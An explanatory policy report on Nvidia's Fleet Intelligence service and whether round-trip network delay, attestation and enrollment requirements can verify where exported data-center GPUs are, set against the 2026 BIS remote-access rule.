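|---|---|---|---|
| List of the agent's code packages | 0.3.4, March 2026 | None | None |
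| User guide | 1.1 | Zones that the customer creates | None |
| Agent's change lists | 1.2.1 to 1.3.0, by June 2026 | Zone name set on the agent | None |
| Agent's usage and configuration manuals | Undated, 1.3.0 or later judging by their contents | Zone name only | None |
| Reference pages for server records and inventory reports | Undated, with field names from before 1.9 | City, region, country and coordinates | None |

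Nvidia also offers customers a command-line program for retrieving their data. The commands Nvidia lists cover zones, servers, alerts, events and reports, among other things, but none of them checks a location.

Nvidia added timing of incoming machine information to the cloud service in version 1.5. This is the closest thing to a delay measurement, but it could include time the data spent waiting in a queue, so it would be a poor guide to distance unless Nvidia separated out the time spent on the network.

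These findings make it fairly unlikely that the agent had a dedicated location test by mid-2026, though a package called "attestation" or "exporter" could still contain a timing function. They are much weaker evidence that the service as a whole had no such test. When the agent connects to Nvidia, the two computers exchange several short messages before any data flow, and Nvidia's server can time the replies without special code in the agent. The official who told Reuters that the software would use the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers may have been describing this method.

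Press reports have continued to describe the service that way. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (1 December 2026) says Fleet Intelligence uses telemetry and communications latency to judge whether chips are at authorized locations. This is weak confirmation, because EconoTimes is a minor outlet and may have been repeating the Reuters report from a year earlier.

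## How a time delay becomes an estimate of the country

The method the Nvidia official described to Reuters depends on the speed of light. The round-trip time is how long a message takes to travel from one of Nvidia's servers to a GPU's data center, plus how long the answer takes to come back. Engineers measure it in milliseconds (ms), or thousandths of a second, and have long used a short test message called a "ping" to do so.

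### The greatest possible distance

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so the verifier multiplies the travel time by that speed and divides by two:

greatest distance = 200 km/ms × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Processing time is how long the responding machine takes to prepare its reply. A verifier who doesn't know it can treat it as zero, which may make the maximum distance larger than necessary but never too small. Each millisecond of round-trip time then adds 100 km to the maximum distance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) took this kind of calculation from research on where cloud companies keep their customers' data and applied it to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024).

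Suppose a company says that its GPU is in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets an answer from it in 3 ms. The GPU is then at most 300 km from Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 ms even over a perfectly straight cable. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so any answer that reaches this server within about 19 ms rules out both Hainan and the mainland.

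The same 3 ms does not show that the GPU is in Malaysia, because a circle of 300 km around Singapore includes Singapore itself and part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra as well as southern Malaysia. Measurements from more servers can narrow the area, because the GPU must lie where all the circles overlap. But if two data centers stand 20 km apart on opposite sides of the strait between Malaysia and Singapore, their minimum round-trip times to any server differ by at most 0.2 ms, which ordinary network noise can easily hide. It is therefore much easier to show that a chip is not in China, which is what matters in most smuggling cases, than to name the country it is in.

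If a server in the western United States measures a delay of 180 ms, the GPU must be within 18,000 km of it. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that circle covers nearly the whole planet. Even with a perfect connection, a GPU in southern Malaysia, about 13,600 km from San Francisco, could not respond to a server there in less than 136 ms. Shenzhen, 11,100 km from San Francisco, would still be well inside the circle.

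### Why a long delay proves little

A short delay rules out distant places, but a long one rules out very little, because the verifier cannot tell whether the machine is far away, the network is congested, or the message took a detour. For this reason, Alpay and Alpay (2026), who tested location checks on rented GPUs in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time "one-sided evidence."

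IAPS suggests that verifiers set a hard cutoff and treat a restricted location as still possible if an answer takes longer, whatever the owner claims. In the Singapore example, the cutoff for China would be about 19 ms. If an answer took 40 ms, the GPU could be in China or elsewhere, and the owner would need some other way to prove that it wasn't in China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that a suspiciously wide range of possible locations could itself prompt regulators to look more closely.

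Internet messages often take detours because their routes depend on commercial agreements between networks as well as geography. IAPS describes a route from Moscow to New York that passes through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covers 11,050 km, although the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. It also gives an average round-trip time of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. Converting these delays directly into distances would wrongly place Shanghai slightly farther from Seoul than Bratislava. The greatest-distance formula avoids this mistake because it excludes no place on Earth at either delay.

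Repeating the measurement removes some of the noise. A later implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, has each server send about 20 pings in a row and keep only the shortest round-trip time. Congestion can only add time, so the shortest result is closest to the true travel time. Repetition doesn't correct for a permanent detour, which lengthens every ping.

The 200 km/ms figure assumes fiber, and some links carry signals faster. A verifier who wants a limit that no equipment can beat would have to use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km/ms. In the Singapore example, the 3 ms answer would then allow a distance of up to 450 km, and an answer from Shenzhen would take at least 17 ms, so the conclusion would still hold. Closer to a border, the wider radius makes it harder to show which country a chip is in. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS expected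 that chips close to a server would often fail to prove it, perhaps in more than half of cases.

### The servers that do the measuring

The number and placement of the measuring servers, which researchers call landmark servers, determine what a delay-based system can show. In tests that illustrate this, Alpay and Alpay tried to confirm the advertised locations of rented GPUs using measuring points with published coordinates, then checked whether the same measurements would wrongly accept false locations.

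| Machine tested | Measuring points used | Radius of the smallest circle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server advertised as being in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Excluded nine distant cities, but not Reykjavik |
| A server with a V100, an older Nvidia GPU | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the advertised site; excluded all 11 false locations |
| A server with a B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the advertised site; excluded all 11 false locations |

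The best result came from a measuring point so close to the B200 that the answer took only 0.79 ms. The V100 had no honest measuring point nearly as close. In the Sofia test, the smallest circle would have covered most of Europe. The type of GPU did not cause these differences.

The tests are weaker evidence of what an enforcement system could do. Most of the false locations in the Sofia test were on other continents, and it is easy to rule out Sydney for a server in Bulgaria. The 44 km is measured from the site the provider advertised, because the researchers had no independent proof of where the machine was. In the B200 test, they also had to discard a 169th measuring point that had reported an impossibly fast response, apparently because its own registered location was wrong. Distance limits are reliable only if the verifier knows where the measuring servers are.

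IAPS proposes spacing the servers according to the distance from restricted countries. A place counts as covered if the nearest restricted territory is beyond the greatest distance the measured delay allows. Several servers would probably be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. For instance, a server in São Paulo could accept an answer that takes 100 ms and still rule out both China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, IAPS would want a server for each major metropolitan area or subregion. According to the implementation plan, the servers should also connect directly to the internet providers that the chips' owners use, because a cloud company's private network can add delay.

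*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) also recommends dense networks of servers near places with a high risk of diversion. It describes Nvidia's technology as measuring delays to servers that Nvidia runs.

Nvidia has not disclosed how many servers it uses for this or where they are, and its release notes for Fleet Intelligence don't list any locations. It could fairly easily have suitable ones. According to the implementation plan, an operator can rent capacity from cloud companies and content delivery networks, which already have machines in many countries. With a server in Singapore, Nvidia could show that GPUs in a well-connected Malaysian data center are not in China. It could not show this for any data center in Malaysia if it measured only from the western United States, however good the connection.

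### How accurate the estimates are

Published accuracy figures look more consistent than they are, because they describe different kinds of result under different conditions.

The most recent figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which assessed ping-based verification in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from a Tech Times report. Voltgrid News does not give the conditions, but under the formula, a server needs an answer within about a third of a millisecond to establish a strict limit of 32 km, so it has to be in or near the same city as the chip. Even at that accuracy, Voltgrid News notes, the method cannot reliably tell nearby data centers apart.

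The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km). That is close to what Alpay and Alpay achieved with their nearest measuring point, but it is an advocacy group's round number for general use, and it should not carry much weight because the result depends so heavily on the servers.

The implementation plan reports that in academic studies, Kohls and Diaz located machines in Europe with a median error below 100 km, using 80 servers from a network of 3,500, and Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States with 450 servers. IAPS cites an algorithm with a median error below 10 km where servers are numerous and well distributed. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide, but doesn't say how large an error it counts as good.

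A median error of 100 km means half the estimates are off by more than that. The European and American results also come from regions with dense, well-connected networks. The implementation plan warns that providers in countries with less developed infrastructure may send domestic traffic through another country, which could make a machine look much farther away than it is. The accuracy should therefore be tested in Southeast Asia, where many of the known smuggling routes begin, before anyone applies a figure from Germany or Texas to that region.

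The distance to the border matters as much as the size of the error. An error of 100 km is harmless in Kuala Lumpur, which is more than 1,800 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, but it would be serious in the Polish city of Gdansk, which is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

### Strict limit or best guess

Nvidia's announcement allows two readings, and they would give a regulator very different kinds of evidence.

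Nvidia may calculate a strict limit from servers close to the chip, as in the Singapore example. Such a limit can exclude China with near certainty. If the delay is too long, the result is inconclusive.

Alternatively, Nvidia may compare the delays with values it expects from different places and report the best match. This is closer to how ordinary internet geolocation works. Suppose past measurements from Singapore show that machines in southern Malaysia usually answer in 2 to 5 ms and machines in Shenzhen in 35 to 45 ms. A GPU that answers in 38 ms looks like one in Shenzhen. A strict limit could not support that conclusion, because a GPU that answers in 38 ms could be anywhere within 3,800 km, including all of Malaysia. The statistical method therefore gets information from long delays as well as short ones, but it can be wrong, because a Malaysian data center with a poor connection would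 look like one in China.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a more elaborate version. For each server, the verifier uses past data to estimate how probable a given delay is from each place. It then combines the probabilities for all the servers and picks the most likely location.

Some methods fall in between. In the implementation plan, the servers first ping one another across distances they already know. They then use the results to draw a curve of the greatest distance that each delay normally allows, placed so that about 95% of the measurements fall below it. The resulting circles are much smaller than those based on the speed of light, but this limit is empirical, and about 5% of the original measurements exceeded it.

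The evidence moderately favors the statistical reading. The official compared the expected accuracy with that of other internet-based services, which would be an odd way to describe a limit set by the speed of light. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* took the comparison to mean IP geolocation, which looks up a location from a network address. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*, an aggregator's summary of press coverage, describes simple checks that compare response times with a lookup table of expected times. In December 2026, EconoTimes wrote that Fleet Intelligence combined delay with "other technical measurements", which would fit a best guess from several clues. None of these outlets cites an Nvidia document, and they may all be elaborating on the Reuters report. Nvidia hasn't mentioned nearby measuring servers, which also favors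 the statistical reading, but a company might well keep their locations secret for security reasons.

Avellar and Grunewald lean toward the strict reading. They present Nvidia's technology as an application of the landmark-server method, which uses response time to check whether a chip is within a feasible distance. Nvidia could also use the same measurements both ways, showing customers a best guess and applying the strict limit only where it matters.

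If the statistical reading is right, "similar accuracy" probably means that the software would usually get the country right for an ordinary data center and the city less often. That is a reasonable standard for an operator with nothing to hide, but a weak one for enforcement, even if everyone is honest. If the estimate were right for 99% of the more than 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers, over 1,000 would appear in the wrong country. The errors would also cluster, because all the GPUs in a data center usually share its internet connection, so a single unusual route could make a whole site appear to have moved abroad.

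Repeated measurements would catch some of these errors. The implementation plan calls for flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days, then checking the network path and asking internet providers about unusual routes. That should protect an operator from being flagged because of temporary network problems. Even with these checks, a statistical match would not be equivalent to a strict limit, so a regulator who sees "Malaysia" in a report needs to know which one it is based on.

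### Tying the answer to the chip

Even a perfect measurement gives only the distance to whichever machine answers. A GPU does not normally answer pings. The server's main processor handles the network connection, and the operator may have put a proxy or firewall in front of it. An answer in 3 ms therefore shows that some machine is near Singapore, but it does not locate a particular GPU unless the verifier has another reason to think that the GPU is there too.

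The verifier can time attestation by starting a clock when it sends the random number and stopping it when the signature arrives. The resulting distance limit applies to the GPU itself, because only that GPU can produce the signature. The main processor still has to pass the messages along, but the implementation plan requires that it be unable to copy the GPU's credentials or produce signed answers itself.

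Signing takes time, which can make the distance limit much less precise. If the GPU near Singapore needed 50 ms to sign, the answer would arrive after 53 ms and the limit would grow from 300 km to 5,300 km, which includes Shenzhen. The verifier could subtract the signing time, as the formula allows, but only the part that the chip is certain to need. If the verifier subtracted 50 ms but the chip signed in 20 ms, the circle's radius would be 3,000 km too small and the circle might exclude the chip's real location. A practical system therefore needs either a very fast signature or a design that does the slow cryptography before the clock starts.

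Much of this protection disappears if software on the customer's server does the timing. The agent could measure how long Nvidia's service takes to answer and report the result, but Nvidia would then be trusting a number from the customer, much as it does with the compute zone. Nvidia can avoid this by doing the timing on its own server. But if it times only the ordinary connection, it learns the distance to the machine that answers and has to assume that the GPU is in the same place.

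This gap remains in Alpay and Alpay's work. They identify each GPU by a fingerprint, a pattern of tiny differences in how fast parts of the chip reach its memory, and store it in the same certificate as the location measurements. They argue that this ties the location to the chip. In the B200 test, however, the measuring points timed a network port on the server, while a separate program measured the GPU. The certificate shows that nobody has altered either record since, but the timed answer did not come from the GPU.

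In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel also propose identifying GPUs by hardware fingerprints instead of stored keys. In small tests, they re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. With either method, a well-resourced operator may find ways to distort the result, so a passing check is strong evidence but not proof.

Nvidia has the main components of a timed, signed answer. Its newer GPUs can sign a random number for Fleet Intelligence, and Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of delay-based verification has already worked on the H100. Reuters' sources said that the location feature would use confidential computing, which suggests that Nvidia at least considered combining the two. But its public description of attestation does not mention timing. Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot use attestation in Fleet Intelligence, so the software cannot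 combine the two for them at present. Any location it reports for an H200 is therefore, at most, the location of the server reported to contain it.

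## Who installs it: customers' incentives and the later requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia let customers choose whether to install its monitoring service's software agent, on which servers, and what it would report. They could remove it with one command. Nvidia announced no consequence for declining, and GPUs worked just as well without the agent. The service could therefore locate a GPU only if its owner had chosen to install the agent.

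### Reasons to install it

Most of the reasons to install Fleet Intelligence concern how well GPUs run, not smuggling. A large training job runs on many GPUs that have to stay in step, so a fault in one can hold up the rest. Nvidia warned in its launch post that a hot spot, a badly configured driver or a subtle hardware fault could slow jobs, waste money and make operators miss the service levels they had promised. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) dates the post to 11 May 2026. Fleet Intelligence analyzes each error alongside the server's history, recommends a repair and can alert engineers by email or Slack. Customers can also set an alert for idle GPUs.

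Even a small reduction in GPU downtime can save a large operator a lot of money. Suppose a neocloud rents out 1,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each (an invented price). If faults keep 2% of them out of action, it loses about $525,000 a year. A tool that prevented a tenth of those losses would save about $52,500 a year, which would soon cover the cost of an engineer's time to install it.

Nvidia charges nothing for the service, but this is a limited incentive because operators can also run GPUd and DCGM, the software its agent is built on, for free. A large cloud company has probably done so for years. Nvidia's hosted service adds a single view of several data centers, attestation, and health checks based on Nvidia's experience with DGX Cloud, its own cloud of hundreds of thousands of GPUs. These features, and the failure predictions Nvidia plans to add, are probably most useful to small and medium-sized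 operators, which have too few failures of their own to learn much from.

The two early users Nvidia named, Lambda and IREN, both rent out GPU computing power. In a testimonial in the launch post, Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, said that the alerts caught "both active failures and early warning signs" and that setup took little work. Li did not mention location or export rules. The testimonial describes the experience of Lambda's research team, so it doesn't show that Lambda had installed the agent on every GPU it rents out.

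The inventory is useful for compliance too. An operator with servers in several countries needs a list of them anyway, and Fleet Intelligence can produce one with serial numbers and signatures. If BIS audits the operator, a signed report could save staff from reading labels off the racks. The operator would still have to persuade BIS that the listed locations were right.

Some companies hope that using the software will make licensing easier. International Computer Concepts, a reseller based in Illinois, opened a hub in Malaysia after finding customers in the region. Its vice president of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin (2026) that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped get its customers approved for GPUs: "by all means, we're going to do it". Malaysian buyers needed US licenses by the time Martin reported the remark on 30 November 2026, in *Nvidia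 To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Rudometkin had reason to make his promise conditional, because Nvidia did not say when it announced the requirement that BIS would favor customers who use the tool.

### Reasons to refuse

An operator that enrolls gives Nvidia minute-by-minute figures on how busy its GPUs are. Nvidia could learn that a neocloud was struggling to find tenants while negotiating its next order with them. Nvidia also runs its own cloud, so some of its customers would be sharing the figures with a competitor. Nothing suggests that Nvidia uses the data against its customers, but a cautious operator would want a contract that forbids it.

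The operator's tenants may also have concerns. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) explains to German readers what data the service collects and what tenants should clarify. A hospital or bank that rents GPUs may have promised its own customers that no outside company can observe its systems. The agent doesn't read the tenant's data, but the tenant's lawyers will probably want that in writing.

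Many security teams would review any program that needs administrator rights and regularly contacts an outside service, even if its source code is public. They would have to repeat the review when Nvidia released new versions. Some data centers have no internet connection because they handle military or other secret work. They could run the agent offline, but Nvidia's servers could not then use connection timing to check where the GPUs are.

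A government that buys GPUs to avoid depending on foreign clouds may also be reluctant to tell an American company how many it has and how heavily it uses them, particularly now that Nvidia advertises the tool for audits by a US agency. In China, where officials had already questioned Nvidia about tracking, a lawful buyer of H200s could get into trouble with the government for enrolling them.

These objections mostly follow from how the service works, and how many customers share them is unclear. Rudometkin complained about the licensing, not the software. An ordinary neocloud with an internet connection seems to have a reasonable but not overwhelming case for enrolling, while a ministry with an isolated network has a poor one.

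### Why smugglers would stay out

An optional tool has an obvious weakness as a defense against smuggling. The argument runs as follows:

1. The owner of a GPU decides whether to enroll it.
2. An owner who refuses loses nothing except the monitoring.
3. Somebody who plans to divert a GPU takes a risk by enrolling it, because the service could record where it went or when it disappeared.
4. Honest owners have ordinary reasons to enroll, and some of them do.
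5. The enrolled GPUs therefore belong mostly to honest owners, and their clean record reveals little about everyone else's GPUs.

The argument is sound for the service as Nvidia offered it in December 2025. The two named early users are also consistent with it, since neither is an obvious suspect for diverting chips to China. Lambda is an American company, and IREN, which began in Australia, runs large data centers in Texas and Canada.

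Smugglers could, however, benefit from enrolling some of their GPUs. A cloud provider that diverts half its order could easily look honest by enrolling the other half, which could make the diversion harder to detect.

But the person who enrolls a GPU may not be the one who diverts it. An honest operator might sell old servers to a dealer who ships them to China, or an employee might steal them. The service would then have records from before the diversion, including serial numbers that investigators could trace.

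### What voluntary coverage can still do

Defenders of an optional tool can reply that each honest owner who enrolls leaves fewer GPUs to investigate. BIS has few inspectors, and knowing which data centers they could skip would help them.

The benefit depends heavily on how many honest owners enroll their GPUs. As an invented example, suppose Nvidia has sold 100,000 GPUs in a region, and smugglers have diverted 5,000 of them and enrolled none. An inspector picks an unenrolled GPU at random from the sales records and tries to find it.

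| Share of honest owners' GPUs enrolled | Honest GPUs enrolled | Honest GPUs not enrolled | Diverted GPUs | Chance that the inspector picks a diverted GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 5.0% |
| 2% | 1,900 | 93,100 | 5,000 | 5.1% |
| 40% | 38,000 | 57,000 | 5,000 | 8.1% |
| 90% | 85,500 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 34% |
| 99% | 94,050 | 950 | 5,000 | 84% |

With 2% enrollment, the tool barely helps the inspector. Even at 40%, more than nine in ten of the inspector's picks would still be honest owners. The search becomes much easier only when nearly every honest owner has enrolled, which is unlikely in a voluntary program because some have good reasons to refuse. An isolated military data center, for example, might not enroll, and it would then look the same to the inspector as a smuggler's empty warehouse.

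The example also assumes that the sales records show who has each GPU. Servers can change hands several times, so the inspector may know that a GPU is missing from Fleet Intelligence without knowing who has it.

An enrolled GPU that stops reporting is a better lead than a GPU that was never enrolled. Suppose 38,000 GPUs are enrolled, and 1% of them, or 380, stop reporting each month for innocent reasons such as a broken part, a network fault or a canceled subscription to the service. If another 50 enrolled GPUs are diverted to China that month, 430 stop reporting, and about 12% of those are diverted. An inspector who checked these GPUs would find diverted ones more often than by picking at random from the unenrolled GPUs, and would already know the last address each GPU reported from and who enrolled it.

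When and where GPUs go silent could also help explain why. Broken GPUs fail at different times in different racks, whereas someone shipping 50 GPUs elsewhere would probably unplug them together. But a whole site would also go silent at once if its operator changed the monitoring software or the power went out, so someone has to call to find out the cause. Nvidia says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Looking for silent GPUs would be a sensible way to choose which sites to visit, but Nvidia has not said it does this.

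### How large 100,000 GPUs is

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs "in the field" and that the number was growing. Nvidia did not say what share of the GPUs in use this was. A precise share is hard to calculate without a count of those GPUs, but Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling allows a rough calculation. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, the total was around 22 million H100-equivalents.

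If each covered GPU counted as one H100, Fleet Intelligence would cover about 0.5% of that total. This may be too low, because many of the covered GPUs are probably faster Blackwells and the total includes other companies' chips. Under the generous assumptions that every covered GPU is worth three H100s and that Nvidia made only half of the world's AI computing power, the share would be just under 3%. Nvidia also sold chips throughout 2026, which lowers the share. The service therefore probably covers between a fraction of 1% and 3% of Nvidia's computing power, which would put it near the 2% row of the table.

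Other comparisons make the figure look small too. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider under investigation, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's own DGX Cloud has hundreds of thousands, so Nvidia either excludes its own fleet from the figure or hasn't enrolled most of it. The phrase "in the field" suggests the figure covers only customers' GPUs.

Still, the service had been generally available for less than seven months, and few business tools reach a large share of their market that fast. How much the 100,000 GPUs help enforcement depends on where they are. They would be useful if they included most of the GPUs in Malaysian neoclouds, but having all of them in Texas would help very little. Nvidia gave no breakdown by country.

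### The condition for partners in Southeast Asia

In early November 2026, Nvidia began telling its data-center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Fleet Intelligence would not help much in checking compliance, because it does not identify tenants.

Later that week, Bloomberg reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia would have to enroll in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware relayed the report on 6 November in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* and noted that Nvidia was not immediately available for comment. The evidence for the requirement is therefore Bloomberg's report, though the requirement fits well with what Nvidia announced at the end of the month.

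This was a substantial change from December 2025, because a provider now had to accept the monitoring to get the status. A provider that could do without the status could apparently still decline, and a smuggler's shell company would have little use for official recognition, which invites attention. The condition was better suited to the larger trade, in which a real cloud provider diverts part of its stock, because such a company needs to look respectable to buy in bulk.

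### The rule on remote access

Later in November, BIS issued a rule on remote access that changed the position of the whole region. Until then, a Chinese company could lawfully rent remote access to chips that it could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls, in the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

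The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It contains two separate license requirements that affect cloud providers abroad:

| | Data-center requirement | Five-country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| When an exporter needs a license | It knows that the chips are for a data center that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, or to their subsidiaries | It is sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
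| Where the data center is | Anywhere | In one of the five countries |
| Main exclusion | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter meets reporting requirements |
| Main concern | Chinese companies renting chips | Diversion of the chips themselves |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold, which is a small cluster for a neocloud. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because the rule adds together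 data centers that are networked to work as a unit.

Either requirement can apply without the other. A Norwegian data center that wants new chips so it can rent 1,000 H100s to a Beijing company falls under the data-center requirement, even though Norway is not one of the five countries. A Malaysian neocloud falls under the five-country requirement even if all its tenants are Malaysian. An American company building a data center in Malaysia can be exempt from the five-country requirement, but it still needs a license if it plans to supply a Chinese developer with as much computing power as 1,000 H100s.

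The data-center requirement can also apply long after delivery. If an operator starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold with chips it already has, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a license. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain one if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS will review these applications case by case. It is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

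Press summaries can mislead readers about who the rule covers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) places the restricted data centers in arms-embargoed nations, but the rule restricts customers whose companies are based in those nations, wherever their data centers are. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* describes the data-center requirement correctly but leaves out the five countries. Martin explains the license for the five countries but not the data-center requirement. A Thai neocloud that read only TechPowerUp might wrongly conclude that it needed no license as long as it turned away Chinese tenants.

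Fleet Intelligence is relevant mainly to the five-country requirement. BIS chose those countries because it saw a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there would go elsewhere, and a credible report that GPUs are still in Malaysia addresses that risk. Such a report helps much less with the data-center requirement, which concerns who is using the chips. For that requirement, BIS expects data centers and exporters to investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. In the rule's summary, BIS asks for this due diligence and does not mention location verification.

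TechPowerUp also writes that Fleet Intelligence will help apply the remote-access rule worldwide. Nvidia's release lists Fleet Intelligence and the rule as separate commitments under different headings. Nvidia promises to implement the rule worldwide but doesn't say it will use Fleet Intelligence to do so.

The license requirement for the five countries probably increased adoption more than any feature of the software did. Previously, a Malaysian neocloud could buy GPUs without U.S. approval, so proof of their location had little commercial value. Now each sale needs approval, and anything that makes approval more likely is worth money to both the buyer and the reseller. Rudometkin called the new process "another hurdle" and said honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance. A free tool that shortened the process by a few weeks would appeal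 even to an operator that didn't want its temperature monitoring.

### The halt in shipments

About a week after the rule took effect, press reports said that Nvidia had stopped shipping AI chips to Southeast Asia. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) says that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had instructions to suspend deliveries to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (CNA, 2026) also cites a report of the halt and links the halt to Washington's tighter controls. Both articles appeared on 26 November and seem to draw on the same original report, so they are not independent confirmation.

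The four countries Morales named are all on BIS's list of five, which also includes Brazil. The rule requires a license but does not ban sales, so the halt may have been a pause while exporters worked out which deliveries needed one.

The halt made refusing Nvidia's terms look much riskier to customers in the region. An operator that had planned to fill a new hall with GPUs before the end of the year now had an empty building and no delivery date. The halt also showed that Nvidia could use the server makers to reach buyers it doesn't sell to directly. It would need the same channel to enforce a monitoring requirement.

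### What Nvidia required on 30 November

Four days after those reports, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". The requirement takes up part of one sentence in the press release. Nvidia did not define "neocloud" or explain what makes one non-US.

Le Monde Informatique understood the requirement to cover neoclouds established outside the United States. TechPowerUp put it more broadly, as any non-US cloud provider that rents out Nvidia's data-center GPUs. The difference could matter for a telecom company that rents out some GPUs as a sideline. The location of the headquarters and the location of the data centers could also point in different directions, as with a European neocloud that has a site in Virginia. On the most natural reading, Nvidia's requirement applies as follows:

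| Owner or seller of the GPUs | Does the requirement apply? |
|---|---|
| Neocloud based outside the United States, with data centers there | Yes |
| Neocloud based outside the United States, with some data centers inside it | Probably to the company, but it is unclear whether to its American sites |
| American neocloud with data centers abroad | Probably not |
| Large general-purpose cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft | Probably not |
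| Company, university or government that runs GPUs for its own use | No |
| Reseller or server maker | No, though some of its customers may be covered |

International Computer Concepts, in the last row, would not have to run the agent to resell servers, but a Malaysian neocloud that bought from it would have to run the agent.

Nvidia wrote only that it "will require" the tool. It gave no start date, as Voltgrid News pointed out on the day, although TechPowerUp's wording, that providers "will now have to prove" where their hardware is, makes the change sound immediate. Nvidia's passage on Fleet Intelligence also includes no deadline for existing customers and no penalty for refusing.

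Nvidia also did not say whether the requirement applies only to new orders or also to GPUs that neoclouds already have, or whether a neocloud must enroll every GPU. It did not say whether customers may still switch off attestation and the inventory, as the agent's settings allow, or how long a server may go without reporting before Nvidia asks about it. A neocloud with 5,000 GPUs could interpret "require" strictly and report on all of them every minute, or loosely and install the agent on a few racks.

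Nvidia's most plausible sanction is to stop selling to a customer. It could withhold partner status, as Bloomberg reported for Southeast Asia, or ask server makers not to fill an order. This would be a powerful threat to a company that needs each new generation of chips to stay competitive, but it would matter much less to one that already has all the GPUs it wants, because they keep working without Nvidia's approval.

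### How much of the self-selection problem remains

The requirement improves on the voluntary scheme because a covered neocloud can no longer refuse without explanation, which makes a refusal informative. In the invented example, suppose that neoclouds bought 63,000 of the region's 100,000 GPUs and diverted 3,000 of them, while other buyers bought 37,000 and diverted 2,000. If the neoclouds have to enroll every GPU and the honest ones all comply, 60,000 appear in the service, and the 3,000 missing neocloud GPUs are the diverted ones. Under the voluntary scheme with 40% enrollment, those 3,000 were hidden among tens of thousands of GPUs whose owners had not bothered to enroll.

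That result requires someone to compare enrollments with purchases. Nvidia has its own sales records and could ask server makers for theirs, but it has not said it will compare them with enrollments. If it doesn't, a neocloud can still choose which GPUs to enroll, and it will naturally choose the ones it kept.

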